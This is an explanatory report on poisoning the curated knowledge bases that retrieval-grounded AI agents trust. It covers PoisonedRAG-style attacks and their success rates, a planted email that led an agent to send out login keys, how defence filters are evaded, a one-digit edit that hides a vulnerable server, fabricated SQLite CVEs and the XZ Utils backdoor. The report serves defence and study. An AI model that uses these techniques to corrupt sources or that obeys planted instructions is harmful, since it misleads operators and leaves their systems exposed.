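# Poisoning of curated knowledge bases that AI agents trust

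## How an agent comes to trust a curated source

Knowledge-base poisoning means planting or altering content in a collection of documents so that an AI system that consults it gives false answers or takes harmful actions. It threatens retrieval-grounded agents, which look up documents or records and base their answers and actions on them. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Developers use it because a language model has no information more recent than its training data and sometimes generates false claims. They can also update the corpus, the collection an agent retrieves from, every day without retraining the model.

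Many operators choose curated sources for their agents, such as vulnerability databases, regulations, official documentation and encyclopedias. A curator is a person or body that decides what enters a source or changes in it, such as a software maintainer, an editor or a database analyst. A governed corpus has a responsible body and rules for adding, changing and withdrawing entries. In upstream poisoning, someone plants or alters content in a source before the agent's operator copies or queries it. An operator who runs a careful system can still pass on the false text, because it came from a source the operator had good reason to rely on.

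### From a published record to an answer

Suppose someone asks a company's security agent, "Which release of our image library fixes the flaw announced last week?" The answer is in a CVE record, a public entry that identifies one known software vulnerability. The correct answer is release 4.3, and the company runs 4.2.

Before anyone asks the agent a question, the operator downloads a copy of the vulnerability database, perhaps every night. Software splits each document into passages, because searching short passages finds the relevant lines more precisely than searching whole documents. Passage length is a design choice, and Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tried 128, 256 and 512 characters in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The passages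 and vectors together form the index, the searchable copy of the database that the agent queries.

When the question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the search software compares it with the passages. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a passage T for a question Q as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and for texts, and Sim is a measure of closeness between two vectors, such as the cosine of the angle between them. The software keeps the k best-scoring passages, commonly five or ten. Many systems then run a reranker, a slower model that reads the question alongside each candidate and puts the candidates in a new order. The passages that survive go into the model's context, the text a model has in front of it when it writes, and the model answers "release 4.3". An agent with the right permissions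 may go on to install it.

The score measures how similar a passage is to the question, and no step in this procedure checks whether the passage is true. A record that lists 4.2 as the fix scores as high as one that lists 4.3, because both are equally similar to the question.

The text of the record can change at five points on the way:

1. Submission. A vendor, a researcher or a volunteer proposes an entry or an edit, and the proposal may be false.
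2. Review. The curator accepts, rejects or rewrites the proposal. Reviewers can miss a falsehood, introduce one themselves, or be the attacker, as at XZ Utils, a compression tool whose attacker had become one of its maintainers.
3. Publication. Whoever controls the website, database or release system can put out a text that differs from the one the reviewers approved.
4. Copying. The operator, or a mirror or data vendor in between, takes a copy. It may capture a false version that the curator withdraws an hour later, and anyone who controls the mirror can alter it.
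5. Indexing. The operator's software converts, cuts and stores the text. A fault or an intruder here can change the release number in the index while the official record stays correct.

A check that works at one stage may be useless at another. A content hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. An operator who has the curator's own hash can compare it with the hash of the copy to detect tampering during copying. This comparison won't detect a false record that the curator approved, because the record's hash will match the curator's.

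### False facts, hidden instructions and honest mistakes

If somebody changes 4.3 to 4.2 in the record, the agent reports that the company already runs the fixed release, and the servers stay open to attack. The altered record contains no commands, code or odd wording. *RAGuard* (2026), which describes a layered defence, calls this class of attack factual poisoning, in which an attacker puts false claims into the corpus to change a system's answers.

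Training-data poisoning, by contrast, corrupts the examples from which a model learns, so the damage is in the model's parameters, and removing it may take more training. Upstream poisoning does not change the model, so correcting the record and rebuilding the index undoes it. Until then, any model that retrieves from the index is exposed, regardless of who trained it.

A third kind of attack, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection, hides instructions in text that an agent will retrieve. In one experiment in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by Chang, Bao and colleagues, a single planted email led a multi-agent system running on OpenAI's GPT-4o to send out login keys in more than 80% of trials. Defenders can look for such instructions, since an encyclopedia article or a CVE record should not contain commands addressed to a machine.

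False evidence now appears to be more effective than hidden instructions against search agents. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren et al., 2026) tested 13 models by placing fabricated pages among real search results for 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. It measured the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted queries on which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted, in this case a recommendation of the attacker's product or service. On average, hidden instructions succeeded 0.3% of the time, a single page that imitated an institution 14%, several sources that appeared to agree 25%, and a forged authority cited by further pages 37%. Results varied widely between models, from no successes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31% across all attacks with Gemini 3 Flash.

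Honest error can do the same harm without an attacker. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) added one naturally written false passage per question to a Wikipedia corpus, with no tuning and no embedded instructions, partly to represent the outdated and mistaken entries that any organisation accumulates. Among the questions that each system normally answered correctly and for which the search returned the false passage, a plain RAG system answered 49% wrongly. An agent built on the same model, which could search again and read further, answered 15% wrongly. With a passage crafted to discredit the correct sources, the figures rose to 82% and 44%. An attacker can therefore do more harm than ordinary error through the choice of wording and of which fact to corrupt, but much of the weakness exists without an attacker.

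### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

Zou and colleagues set the terms for most of the research on such attacks. In their experiments the attacker can add a few passages to the corpus, but can neither read the rest of it nor query the model. The attacker picks a set of target questions and a wrong answer for each. A planted passage then has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the search returns it among the k best passages for the target question. The generation condition is that it leads the model to the wrong answer when the model reads it alone. Over M target questions, the attack success rate is

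ASR = (1/M) · Σ 1[LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

where D is the clean corpus, Γ the set of planted passages, E the k passages that the search returns, and Rᵢ the answer the attacker wants for question Qᵢ. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Neither condition is enough alone. Planted passages that only repeated the question came back in every search but produced the wrong answer 3% of the time. Passages optimised only to steer the model never came back, and succeeded 2% of the time. The full attack, which met both conditions, used five planted passages per question with Google's PaLM 2 as the model. It succeeded on 97% of questions against a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, 99% against another of 5.2 million, and 91% against 8.8 million passages from the web. Plain false passages, not tuned for retrieval, still succeeded on 69%, 100% and 57% of questions on the same corpora.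 A large corpus offers little protection by itself, because the model reads only the few passages that the search selects.

Korn fairly objects to this design because the system retrieved five passages and the attacker planted five, so the planted ones could fill the whole context. The model often had no contrary evidence. Later attacks did not rely on that advantage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question, and *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single document can also corrupt answers that depend on several linked facts.

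Another simplification in nearly all of these experiments is that the researchers insert the false passage directly into the corpus. This matters more for curated sources, because the results show what happens once a false text is in the corpus but not how hard it would have been to get it past a curator.

### What has held up

The success rate of over 90% does not hold in general. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks and 7 defences under the same set-up. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of questions on the smaller Wikipedia corpus, down from the original 97%, which they attribute mainly to the change of model. When they added a moderate number of passages containing the correct answer, the rate fell to 11%, and with a large number it fell to 3%. Most searches of the original corpus had returned only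 one correct passage, which left room for planted ones, but in the enlarged versions correct passages crowded them out. One of the newer attacks that rely on a single strong text was less affected, with its success rate falling from 88% to 50% and then to 20%.

A realistic search pipeline also stops most attacks that weren't designed for it, but tailored attacks still get through. When Nie and colleagues added document splitting and reranking, PoisonedRAG's success with GPT-4o fell from 88% to 13%, because splitting broke up the planted text and the reranker ranked passages higher if they answered the question on their own. An attack designed for that pipeline succeeded 92% of the time. In a preliminary case study on 156,000 documents from a network security vendor, *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that attacks carried over from elsewhere never succeeded, while attacks adapted to the corpus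 were always retrieved. Chang and colleagues, who studied hidden instructions, found that natural questions never retrieved untuned malicious text but nearly always retrieved tuned text.

Newer models still often repeat a false passage once it reaches them. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, notes that models have trouble telling false facts in their context from real knowledge. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested eight models with single false passages of about a hundred words. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 repeated a plainly asserted falsehood on 46%, 46% and 30% of questions in three datasets. The most effective attack on GPT-5.5 presented the false answer as a recent update, which raised the rates to 76%, 91% and 69%. This is a particular problem for official sources, because genuine corrections in a database look the same.

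Korn's comparison showed that agents do better when they search further. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that cross-checking often dilutes the effect of a single false page, but that attacks succeed more often again when the attacker can place a coordinated entry in the results of every query. In one of the test sets it covers, the most dangerous misinformation was the kind that is hard to verify.

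Filters are less effective than their published scores suggest. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, PoisonedRAG still succeeded 60% of the time against a detector that looks for unnatural wording. TrustRAG, which groups similar passages and checks for conflicts, cut that to 5%. But *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) retested TrustRAG and seven other defences with planted passages that differed more from one another, and the success rate against TrustRAG rose from about 2% to 29%. Those tests used three small open models, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones.

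In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences. At least 8 used planted passages that contained the target question word for word, and 5 more used passages with telltale lengths or repetitions. Filters could learn to spot these artefacts of the tests. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the repeated question, the search still retrieved 93% of the passages, and the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-alarm rate at the setting actually used, so nobody can tell how many good documents an operator would lose to the filter.

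Some defences compare the retrieved text with what the model learned in training. In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, one of these, AstuteRAG, held the success rate of every attack on GPT-5.2 to 12% or less, but attacks on the smaller GPT-5-mini still succeeded between 31% and 77% of the time. Even the better result comes from general knowledge questions. A model's training doesn't cover a flaw announced last week, and agents consult a database mainly to get recent information.

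These results are reassuring mostly when the attacker adds a passage beside correct ones, but upstream poisoning can change the correct passage itself. An altered CVE record keeps its place in the search results because it still describes the right library and the right flaw, so the attacker meets the retrieval condition with almost no effort. If the corpus holds one record per flaw, no correct passage remains to outweigh the altered one. The record also lacks the repetitions or strange phrasing that filters look for. Kumar and Sahaym explicitly leave out of scope "the veracity of a fluent falsehood with legitimate provenance". Provenance is the record of where a text came from, who changed it and how it was processed.

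### Fewer writers, or more powerful ones

Most people who can write on the open web can't write to a governed corpus. This restriction may reduce the risk of poisoning, or it may concentrate the risk in those who still have access. The expected harm depends on how likely a false text is to enter the source, be returned by a search, and be adopted by the model, and on how many agents read the source. Curation makes a false text less likely to enter, but it may make retrieval and adoption more likely and increase the number of agents that read the source.

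One can argue that curation reduces the risk of poisoning, because every attack described above needs a false text in the corpus and governance makes it harder to insert one. On the open web, an attacker can put up a site for a fake institute, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both, without anyone's permission. A corpus that accepts only the records of one named body excludes all of these pages. That body can require contributors to identify themselves. It can also keep earlier versions and withdraw a false entry for everyone who queries it directly, and its many users have their own reasons to report mistakes. Operators can also require attestation, a signed statement about a file's origin or processing that others can check. RAGShield, for example, is a design that puts signatures and trust scores on every document. Filters on the agent's side have repeatedly failed against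 attacks designed to defeat them, so controlling who may write to the corpus is perhaps the most dependable defence available.

The argument that curation concentrates risk rests on what an attacker gains by getting past the curator. In their test of search agents, Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not control government sites, university sites or Wikipedia, and so had to forge authority. A false record that gets past a curator has the official address, the official format and a valid hash. Operators check their most trusted sources least, and every operator who copies the source copies the falsehood too. A correction reaches them only when they copy the source again. Cross-checking becomes much less useful, since a second database that copied the first will agree with it. In the same test, attacks succeeded more often when more distinct sources seemed to agree, while repeating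 one source made no difference. A falsehood that spreads from one official record into several others may therefore gain the kind of support that sways an agent. When only a few people can write to a source, an attacker can also more easily work out whom to deceive, whose account to steal or whose job to take.

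## The National Vulnerability Database: who writes the records and how they go wrong

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is the US government's public catalogue of known flaws in software and hardware. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run it since 2005. In the month to early April 2026, it had about 300,000 users, who downloaded an average of 22 terabytes a day, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). Scanners compare NVD records with lists of the software on a company's machines, and security agents retrieve the same records to answer questions and plan repairs. NIST writes only part of each record, so an operator who trusts the records is trusting several organisations.

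### How a record is made

Most records start outside NIST. Someone finds a flaw and reports it to a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers. Many software vendors are authorities for their own products. The code-hosting company GitHub issues numbers for open-source projects that ask for them, and published 2,903 records in 2025, according to its *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the CVE Program with sponsorship from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It also issues numbers, often for software whose makers are not authorities.

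The numbering authority writes a description, lists the affected products and versions, adds links to evidence, and may add a severity score and a weakness label. It then publishes the record on the CVE List. NIST's software typically copies new records from the list within an hour, according to NIST. An analyst then reads the linked pages, tags them by type, and fills in three more fields, a step NIST calls enrichment. One field is a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Another is a label from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that cause flaws. The last is an applicability statement, a machine-readable list of affected products and versions. CISA runs a parallel programme called Vulnrichment, whose analysts add their own scores and labels.

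| Field | Who writes and can change it | What a false value does to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description and links | Numbering authority; CISA and NIST can add links | It explains the wrong flaw |
| Affected products and versions | Numbering authority | It clears or flags the wrong machines |
| Severity score | Numbering authority, CISA and NIST, each for its own score | It repairs things in the wrong order |
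| Weakness label | Numbering authority, CISA and NIST, each for its own label | A search by type of flaw misses the record |
| Applicability statement | Mainly NIST, sometimes from a vendor's draft | The scanner behind it misses or misreports machines |

The applicability statement is the field that matters most when an agent decides whether a machine is safe, and the inspectors found that it takes up most of the analysts' enrichment time. NIST alone maintains the dictionary of product names used in these statements, and outsiders had to email their changes for analysts to process by hand. Even large vendors struggled with the format, so analysts redid their entries. CISA stopped writing applicability statements in December 2024, partly because they took so long, which left NIST as the only government source.

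### NIST stops analysing every record

Until 2026, NIST aimed to enrich every record. On April 15, 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would concentrate on priority records. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. NIST's analysts enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

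NIST gives priority to flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software used by the federal government, and flaws in "critical software" as defined by a 2021 executive order, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST still lists all other flaws in the database but marks them "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to ask for an analysis, which it will schedule as resources allow.

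The backlog began in February 2024, when NIST's contract for analysts lapsed. A new contract started in May, but the new team was not fully trained until November. NIST had promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The inspectors calculated that this required processing about 6,200 records a month, but through the end of 2025 NIST never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to over 27,000 by the end of 2025. In April 2026 NIST moved all backlogged records dated before March 1 to Not Scheduled, so most of the backlog left the queue without analysis.

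NIST had always processed the vulnerabilities on CISA's list of exploited flaws first, and none of them were in the backlog. But the inspectors checked 226 of them and found that NIST had taken more than one weekday to process 34%. The inspectors considered one weekday the reasonable limit for flaws that attackers were already using.

Two other changes in the April announcement make a false value more likely to survive. NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. It also no longer re-analyses every record that changes after enrichment, only those with a change it knows will materially affect its analysis. NIST gives changed records the status "Modified After Enrichment" and says it does not routinely review them. A numbering authority can therefore edit a record NIST has already analysed, and perhaps nobody at NIST will read the edit.

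FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, had forecast about 50,000 new records for 2026, and Jerry Gamblin of Cisco had forecast about 70,000. The total had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), compared with 48,171 in all of 2025. At its 2025 pace, NIST could analyse only about four in ten of the 2026 records. *VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026) lists slow additions, conflicting information and missing entries as the most common problems with vulnerability databases, and the time each analysis takes as one of the main causes.

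The agencies have begun to respond. In August NIST asked for public comment on modernising the database for AI-driven research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In September CISA set out a framework for better CVE data. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, described it as a reaction to rising volumes. In November MITRE acknowledged that 87% of its recent records had inaccurate publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). Until MITRE retires the old system responsible, which it plans to do in 2027, an operator who sorts its records by publication time may get them in the wrong order.

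### How often the weakness labels are wrong

*How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) is a large-scale audit of one field, the weakness label. Analysts use these labels to group and search for flaws, and researchers treat them as correct answers when they train or test security tools. An agent asked to find every flaw of one type in a company's software would probably search by label too.

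The audit covered 15,556 records from 2017 to 2026, all for open-source software with a public repair, because the repaired code shows what the original programmer got wrong. It used a tool called CWEAgent, which has two parts, a classifier and an arbitrator. The classifier, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, gathers the description, the advisory and the code, and summarises the flaw under eight headings, such as the root cause, the conditions that trigger it and the safety rule it breaks. It then compares this summary with the same kind of summary for each of the 842 weakness types that MITRE allows as labels, discards most of them, and scores each remaining candidate from 0 to 100. If the result is uncertain, it looks for more evidence, for up to three rounds in all. The classifier never uses the NVD's label. The arbitrator, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the classifier's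 answer with that label and interprets any disagreement.

| Outcome | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 7,732 | 49.70% |
| Different labels that overlap, both acceptable | 3,890 | 25.01% |
| NVD label defensible from another point of view | 990 | 6.36% |
| Evidence contradicts the NVD label | 564 | 3.63% |
| NVD label right, tool wrong | 2,380 | 15.30% |

Only half the labels matched exactly, but most of the mismatches are not errors. The CWE catalogue is a hierarchy with overlapping entries, so a broad label and a narrow one can both be correct for the same flaw. One analyst may also label a flaw by its cause and another by its result. MITRE discourages or forbids using the broadest entries as labels, yet over 16% of the records have one. These labels are rarely wrong, but they can never match exactly because the tool chooses only from the permitted types.

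The most common confirmed error, at 23%, was labelling a flaw by its consequence instead of its cause. For example, CVE-2026-26014 describes encryption software that may use the same random value twice with one key, which lets an attacker recover a secret and forge messages. The NVD labelled it as exposure of sensitive information, so an agent that searched by the label for the cryptographic mistake would miss the record. The second most common error, at 21%, was choosing the wrong label from the right family, such as an illegal write to memory where the code shows an illegal read.

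On 100 test records, the tool's classifier matched the correct label 85% of the time, or 92% if defensible alternatives count. This test was probably easier than the audit, because two of the researchers had kept only records whose label they both found clearly right. The arbitrator decided 90 of 100 test cases correctly. When it marked an NVD label as wrong, it was right 98% of the time, but half of the test cases were known errors, and errors are much rarer in the real database. Two researchers read all 564 records that the arbitrator had flagged and confirmed 434 of them (77%).

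The error rate confirmed by hand is therefore 2.8%, below the headline figure of 3.63%. The true rate could be higher, because the arbitrator missed 16% of the known errors in its test. The researchers also did not manually review the 2,380 records in which the arbitrator agreed with the NVD rather than the classifier.

Quality varied most with the organisation that issued the number. The share of exact matches differed by about 70 percentage points between the highest and lowest organisations. Among the larger contributors, it ranged from 39% for the software company Red Hat to 84% for Wordfence, which secures WordPress websites. GitHub and MITRE, which together issued over two-thirds of the records, had 46% and 49%. Nong and colleagues suggest that users weight a label by its source, since every record names the organisation that issued its number. This is sensible, but part of the difference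 may come from the kinds of flaw that each organisation handles. Labels for cross-site scripting, a common flaw in website software, matched exactly in 89% of cases across the audit, so an organisation that handles many such flaws would tend to score well. Rates of outright error differed much less, from zero to about 4.5%, and the organisations with no errors had each contributed fewer than 80 records.

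An agent cannot avoid the bad labels by looking only at serious flaws, because the evidence contradicted 3.45% of labels on critical flaws, about the same as overall. The yearly figures are uneven, at 1.0% in 2017, 6.1% in 2019 and 3.1% in 2026. They show no steady rise after 2019, although Nong and colleagues argue that quality has declined as the number of records has grown.

Some errors came from the official analysis. CVE-2024-42477 had the correct label when it appeared in August 2024. Three days later, the enrichment step added a second label, for a memory leak that the evidence does not support, and the record still carries both. NIST keeps a history of such changes, but users who download only the current record do not see it.

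### Two honest analysts, two severity scores

Severity scores are harder to audit because they depend on judgment. For each score, an analyst makes eight choices, such as whether the attacker needs an account on the system, and a formula turns them into a number. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General had three of its cybersecurity specialists score a random sample of flaws, with two scoring each one. Of the 69 flaws they managed to analyse, the two specialists agreed on all eight choices for only 8 (12%). A trial with an AI model gave similarly inconsistent results.

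Agreement on all eight choices is a strict standard. If two analysts agreed on each choice 77% of the time, independently of the others, they would agree on all eight in 12% of cases (0.77⁸ ≈ 0.12). Scores that differ in one choice can still be close. NIST replied that its own analysts train for several months and double-check every score. The test shows that two trained people can score the same flaw differently in good faith, but it does not measure how consistent NIST's analysts are or how often NIST and vendors disagree.

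A vendor may have non-public information about a flaw, but it may also want the flaw to look minor. NIST officials said scores might be biased but gave the inspectors no evidence of this. As of August 2025, nearly 80% of participants in the CVE Program included a severity score with their submissions. Under the April 2026 rules, NIST will usually not add its own score to these records, so an agent loses the chance to notice when NIST and the submitter disagree.

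### The invented SQLite flaws

In late July 2026 the CVE List gained dozens of records of flaws that did not exist. A new GitHub account had posted 55 security advisories, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database engine, and MITRE had issued CVE numbers for them. Berger (2026), a researcher at the software security company JFrog, reported in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* that 54 of the 55 were fabricated, apparently with a language model, and that one described a real bug. According to Berger, the NVD quickly rated some of the fabricated flaws critical, and CISA agreed. Red Hat at first gave one the maximum score of 10.0 and cut it to 7.6 by the next day.

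MITRE apparently issued the CVE numbers without testing the claims. Berger notes that MITRE's public form does not verify the submitter's identity and that no step in the system requires proof that a bug exists. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explains that MITRE and most other authorities trust the requester when they assign CVE numbers to flaws in other people's code. These authorities often lack the money, software or details to reproduce a report. Hipp (2026), SQLite's lead developer, wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE had not tried to contact the project.

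JFrog exposed the records as fake with checks that an agent could also run if it had the source code. One record placed the flaw in a function that SQLite's developers added only after the release in question. Another cited lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file that is 2,706 lines long. A third described a repair in release 3.51.3, although the file it named had not changed since 3.51.2. None of the sample attacks worked when the researchers ran them, and SQLite's own list of vulnerabilities included none of the flaws. Hipp adds that the Linux company SUSE ran many of the records through Claude, which identified them as fabricated. Berger's concern is an agent that acts on such a record without examining it, and changes working code to repair a flaw that doesn't exist.

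Security analysts were emailing Hipp about the records by July 29, and MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch two days later, on July 31. Hipp credits pressure from other organisations, because in his experience MITRE ignores SQLite's developers. An operator who copied the database while it held the fake records needs a fresh copy and software that deletes rejected records from the index. A program that only adds new records would keep the fakes indefinitely.

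SQLite is prominent, and several companies looked into the records within days. A false record about an obscure program might last much longer.

A bad record may also stay on the list with a warning attached. CVE-2020-19909, published in 2023, concerned an old bug in the download tool curl that curl's developers said was not a security problem. NIST first scored it 9.8 and later lowered the score to 3.3. MITRE kept the record and marked it as disputed, so an agent that reads only the score and the version range would miss the objection. The curl project became its own numbering authority in 2024, which gives it control over new records about its code. When a participant in the SQLite discussion suggested the same step, Hipp declined because of the bureaucracy. Giving maintainers this control keeps outsiders from adding false records, but users then depend on the maintainers' honesty and security.

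### When the agent reads the wrong record

Even when every record is accurate, an agent can still go wrong if its search returns the record of a different flaw. Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025) tested this in *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* with 500 severe flaws, 50 from each year between 2016 and 2025. They asked three open models, with 3, 24 and 27 billion parameters, how an attacker could exploit each flaw, identifying it only by its CVE number. In one condition, the model also received the NVD's description of that flaw. In another, it received the description of a different flaw whose number ended in the same digits, a mix-up the researchers had seen in ChatGPT's web search.

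They then estimated how much of each answer came from the description. A model represents every token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector. The researchers checked whether a token in the answer pointed in a direction that combinations of the question's vectors could not produce. If it did, and adding the description's vectors removed the difference, they attributed the token to the description:

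A_rag = (1/L) · Σ 1[token i is new relative to Q, but not relative to Q and R together]

L is the number of tokens in the answer, Q is the set of vectors for the question, and R is the set of vectors for the retrieved description.

The scores were nearly the same whether the description was right or wrong, so the models apparently relied on whatever description they received. CVE-2024-5756, for example, is a flaw in a WordPress email plugin that lets an attacker send commands to the site's database. When Google's Gemma 3 was given the wrong description, it explained how to exploit a different plugin by tricking an administrator into clicking a malicious link, and presented this as CVE-2024-5756. With no description, it invented a flaw in VMware server software.

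Models without retrieval have also failed in this way, so dropping the database would not solve the problem of bad records. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 100 made-up CVE numbers. It wrote plausible advisories for 97 and flagged none as fake.

Fayyazi and colleagues report attribution scores but do not count wrong answers. They take the vectors from the model's input layer, before it has combined the words into a meaning, so their measure is probably close to counting the words an answer shares with the description. NVD descriptions usually leave out the CVE number, so the models had little chance to notice the mismatch. Larger current models might do better. Operators can prevent this mistake with ordinary software that fetches a record by its exact number and rejects any other, but that check does not help when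 the right record contains a false value.

### One changed digit

Suppose a record lists all versions of a web server before 2.4.9 as affected, and a company's machine runs 2.4.7. The agent applies a simple rule:

affected if installed version < first fixed version

Since 2.4.7 comes before 2.4.9, the agent reports the machine as vulnerable and schedules an update. Someone then changes 2.4.9 to 2.4.6 in the record. Version 2.4.7 comes after 2.4.6, so the agent now reports the machine as not vulnerable, and nobody updates it.

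The edit also makes the agent report machines on 2.4.6 and 2.4.8 as safe. The results don't change for 2.4.5, which the agent still reports as vulnerable, or for 2.4.9, which is safe, so an operator who tests the agent on a very old machine and a fully updated one will see correct results. The description and severity score also remain accurate.

The numbering authority could make this edit in its list of affected versions, and a NIST analyst could make it in the applicability statement. Anyone who takes over one of their accounts could do the same. If the numbering authority makes the change after enrichment, the applicability statement may still give 2.4.9, because NIST no longer reviews every modified record. An agent that compares the two fields would notice the conflict, but a Not Scheduled record may have no NIST statement to compare.

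The agent can find better evidence outside the database. For open-source software, it can check the project's code history to see whether release 2.4.7 contains the fix. For closed software, it can read the vendor's advisory, but the same people may have written both the advisory and the record. The agent can also compare the record with an earlier copy and, if the range of affected versions has narrowed, hold off on clearing any release that the change removed from the range. Most such changes will be honest corrections, so the agent should ask for confirmation before treating one as an attack.

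General caution in the model would not be enough. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, tested four models, all now outdated, on 384 vulnerabilities and found that they tended to overestimate the risk. This might partly offset a severity score that is too low, but an agent that filters by version first would exclude the machine running 2.4.7 before considering its risk.

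A missing value can have the same effect as a false one. If a record has no applicability statement, a scanner that relies on it finds no match, and an agent may conclude that the machine is safe. The operator should have the agent report such cases as unknown. This precaution matters more since April 2026, because NIST now leaves many records without a statement.

### Error or poisoning

Nobody has shown that the mislabelled records or the SQLite batch were deliberate poisoning. Nong and colleagues describe errors in the records but do not explain why analysts made them. The SQLite batch comes closest to a deliberate case, since somebody submitted dozens of false reports, but Berger, Coopersmith and Hipp identify no motive. The submitter may have wanted credit for discoveries or believed a language model's output without checking it.

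The measured error rate shows that roughly 3 labels in 100 can be wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive the analysts, but it is a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed. These mistakes are scattered across the database, and most probably do little harm to any one company. An attacker would choose the record that matters to the target and make sure to cite functions and line numbers that exist. The attacker could also bypass the database and give a security agent false exploit write-ups.

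The SQLite case shows that a stranger could get an invented flaw into the official records using only a web form. Such a record mostly wastes time, although it may also lead an agent to change working code. Hiding a real flaw is more dangerous but probably harder, because it requires changing an existing record, which only a few organisations can do.

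## XZ Utils: a maintainer who was the attacker

Someone who wants to alter a trusted source can also join the people who run it. Between 2021 and 2024, a contributor using the name Jia Tan did this at XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools, and then released versions with a hidden backdoor (CVE-2024-3094). The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in. Many basic parts of Linux depend on XZ Utils, and *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it.

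XZ Utils supplies code, not facts, but its maintainers acted as curators for the many projects that copied their releases without checking them closely.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, mostly alone and without pay. Jia Tan submitted a first patch on October 29, 2021, which only added a settings file for text editors (Cox, 2024, *Timeline of the xz open source attack*). More patches followed that still look harmless. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 patches by Jia Tan across several GitHub projects.

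In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) classified every line that Jia Tan changed in XZ Utils. Most were in documentation and translations, which take less effort than code and attract less scrutiny, but still build a record of steady help. The changes covered so many languages that Przymus and Durieux suspect Jia Tan used automatic translation. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code competently and answered users' questions.

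In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's patches, although Collin had already accepted four. In May a second account, Dennis Ens, joined in. Collin replied in June that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ Utils was "an unpaid hobby project". Both accounts kept pressing him to hand the project over to someone else. Cox thinks the accounts were probably fake, since many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet. On June 29 Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

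Collin then handed his powers to Jia Tan one at a time. From November 2022, bug reports went to both of them, and by the end of December Jia Tan could change the code directly. Jia Tan made their first release in March 2023 and took control of the project's web page in January 2024.

Other organisations accepted Jia Tan because Collin had. In March 2023, with Collin's approval, Jia Tan became the XZ Utils contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests important open-source programs. Some months later, Jia Tan asked Google not to test a feature that the backdoor would later need. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024), Google's software marked the request as ready to accept because it came from a listed contact with a history of contributions.

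### The altered releases and a slow login

On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added files that looked like test data and contained most of the backdoor. XZ Utils already had many test files because its developers test it on damaged and unusual inputs. Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 on February 24, and the Linux distribution Debian added it to its development edition on February 26.

In early March a memory-checking tool began to report errors in the new version on Red Hat systems. Jia Tan published a decoy fix, then altered the backdoor to remove the errors and released version 5.6.1 on March 9. Jia Tan also asked Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt the new releases. An account called Hans Jansen, which had earlier contributed the feature the backdoor needed, asked Debian to do the same.

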